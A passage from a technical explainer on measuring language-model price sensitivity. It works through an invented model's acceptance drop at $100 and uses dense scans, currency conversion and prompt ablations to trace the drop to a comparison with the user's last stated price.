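The method did little to improve helpfulness ratings because a model's bias toward particular numbers can depend on the task. Four of the five models gave most replies a 3, although 4 was the most common human score. These models seldom chose 3 when picking a random number, so the correction made a rating of 3 even more likely.

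Choosing λ also requires examples with human scores, and a preference study has no correct prices to use in their place. The method corrects numbers that a model writes, so it could help with a question such as "What is the highest fee you would pay?", but it does not correct the model's reaction to a fee in the prompt.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose another version of the invented model accepts $99 and refuses $100 for the two-hour wait. The researcher has tried only $80, $90, $99, $100 and $120. The prompt includes the fact that the user's last appointment cost $100, and the model reads each digit as a separate token.

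Four tests follow, all at temperature 1 and in both option orders. The table shows the results expected under each candidate cause, and its last row gives the actual results. The exchange rate is again €0.93 to the dollar.

| Candidate cause | Every dollar from $85 to $115 | All prices in euros | All numbers in words | Last price left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth preference, with or without log compression | Steady fall | Flip near €93 | No change | No change |
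| Round-number effect | Recovery at $101 | Flip leaves €93 | No change | No change |
| Three-digit numeral or its tokens | Lasting drop at $100 | Drop moves to €100 | Drop disappears | No change |
| Learned cutoff | Lasting drop at $100 | Drop at €93 | No change | No change |
| Pull towards the last price | Steady fall | Flip near €93 | No change | Whole curve shifts |
| Comparison with the last price | Lasting drop at $100 | Drop at €93 | No change | Drop disappears |
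| **Result** | **Lasting drop at $100** | **Drop at €93** | **No change** | **Drop disappears** |

In the dense scan, acceptance falls from 86% at $99 to 20% at $100 and is 17% at $101. The log odds drop by 3.2 between $99 and $100, compared with 0.2 between other neighbouring fees. This rules out a smooth preference, log compression and a gradual pull towards the last price as causes of the flip, and shows that the flip was not an artefact of testing only a few amounts. Acceptance also does not recover at $101, as it would with a round-number effect. The flip could still come from how the number is written, a learned cutoff or a comparison with the last price.

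The researcher then converts both the fee and the last price to euros. Acceptance falls from 86% at €92 to 20% at €93, with no further jump at €100. Because 92 and 93 have the same number of digits and tokens, the appearance of a third digit cannot be causing the drop. The drop also stays at one hundred dollars when every number is written in words, which confirms this. Neither test shows whether the model uses a learned cutoff or compares the fee with the last price, because the last price was worth $100 throughout.

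Leaving out the last price separates them:

| Fee | Accepts with the last price in the prompt | Accepts without it |
|---|---|---|
| $99 | 86% | 86% |
| $100 | 20% | 83% |
| $101 | 17% | 80% |
| $108 | 5% | 50% |

When the researcher removes the sentence giving the last price, the sudden drop in acceptance disappears and the switch point is $108. A general rule about $100 should still have applied, but the sentence might have prompted the model to apply such a rule. The researcher therefore puts the sentence back with a last price of $95, and acceptance now falls from 94% at $94 to 40% at $95. A rule about $100 would have kept the drop at $100, so the model must be comparing the fee with the last price.

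The $108 switch point still comes from only one wording. To test whether it reflects the value of the user's time, the researcher repeats the scan with the other wordings and with a three-hour wait, which should raise the switch point.
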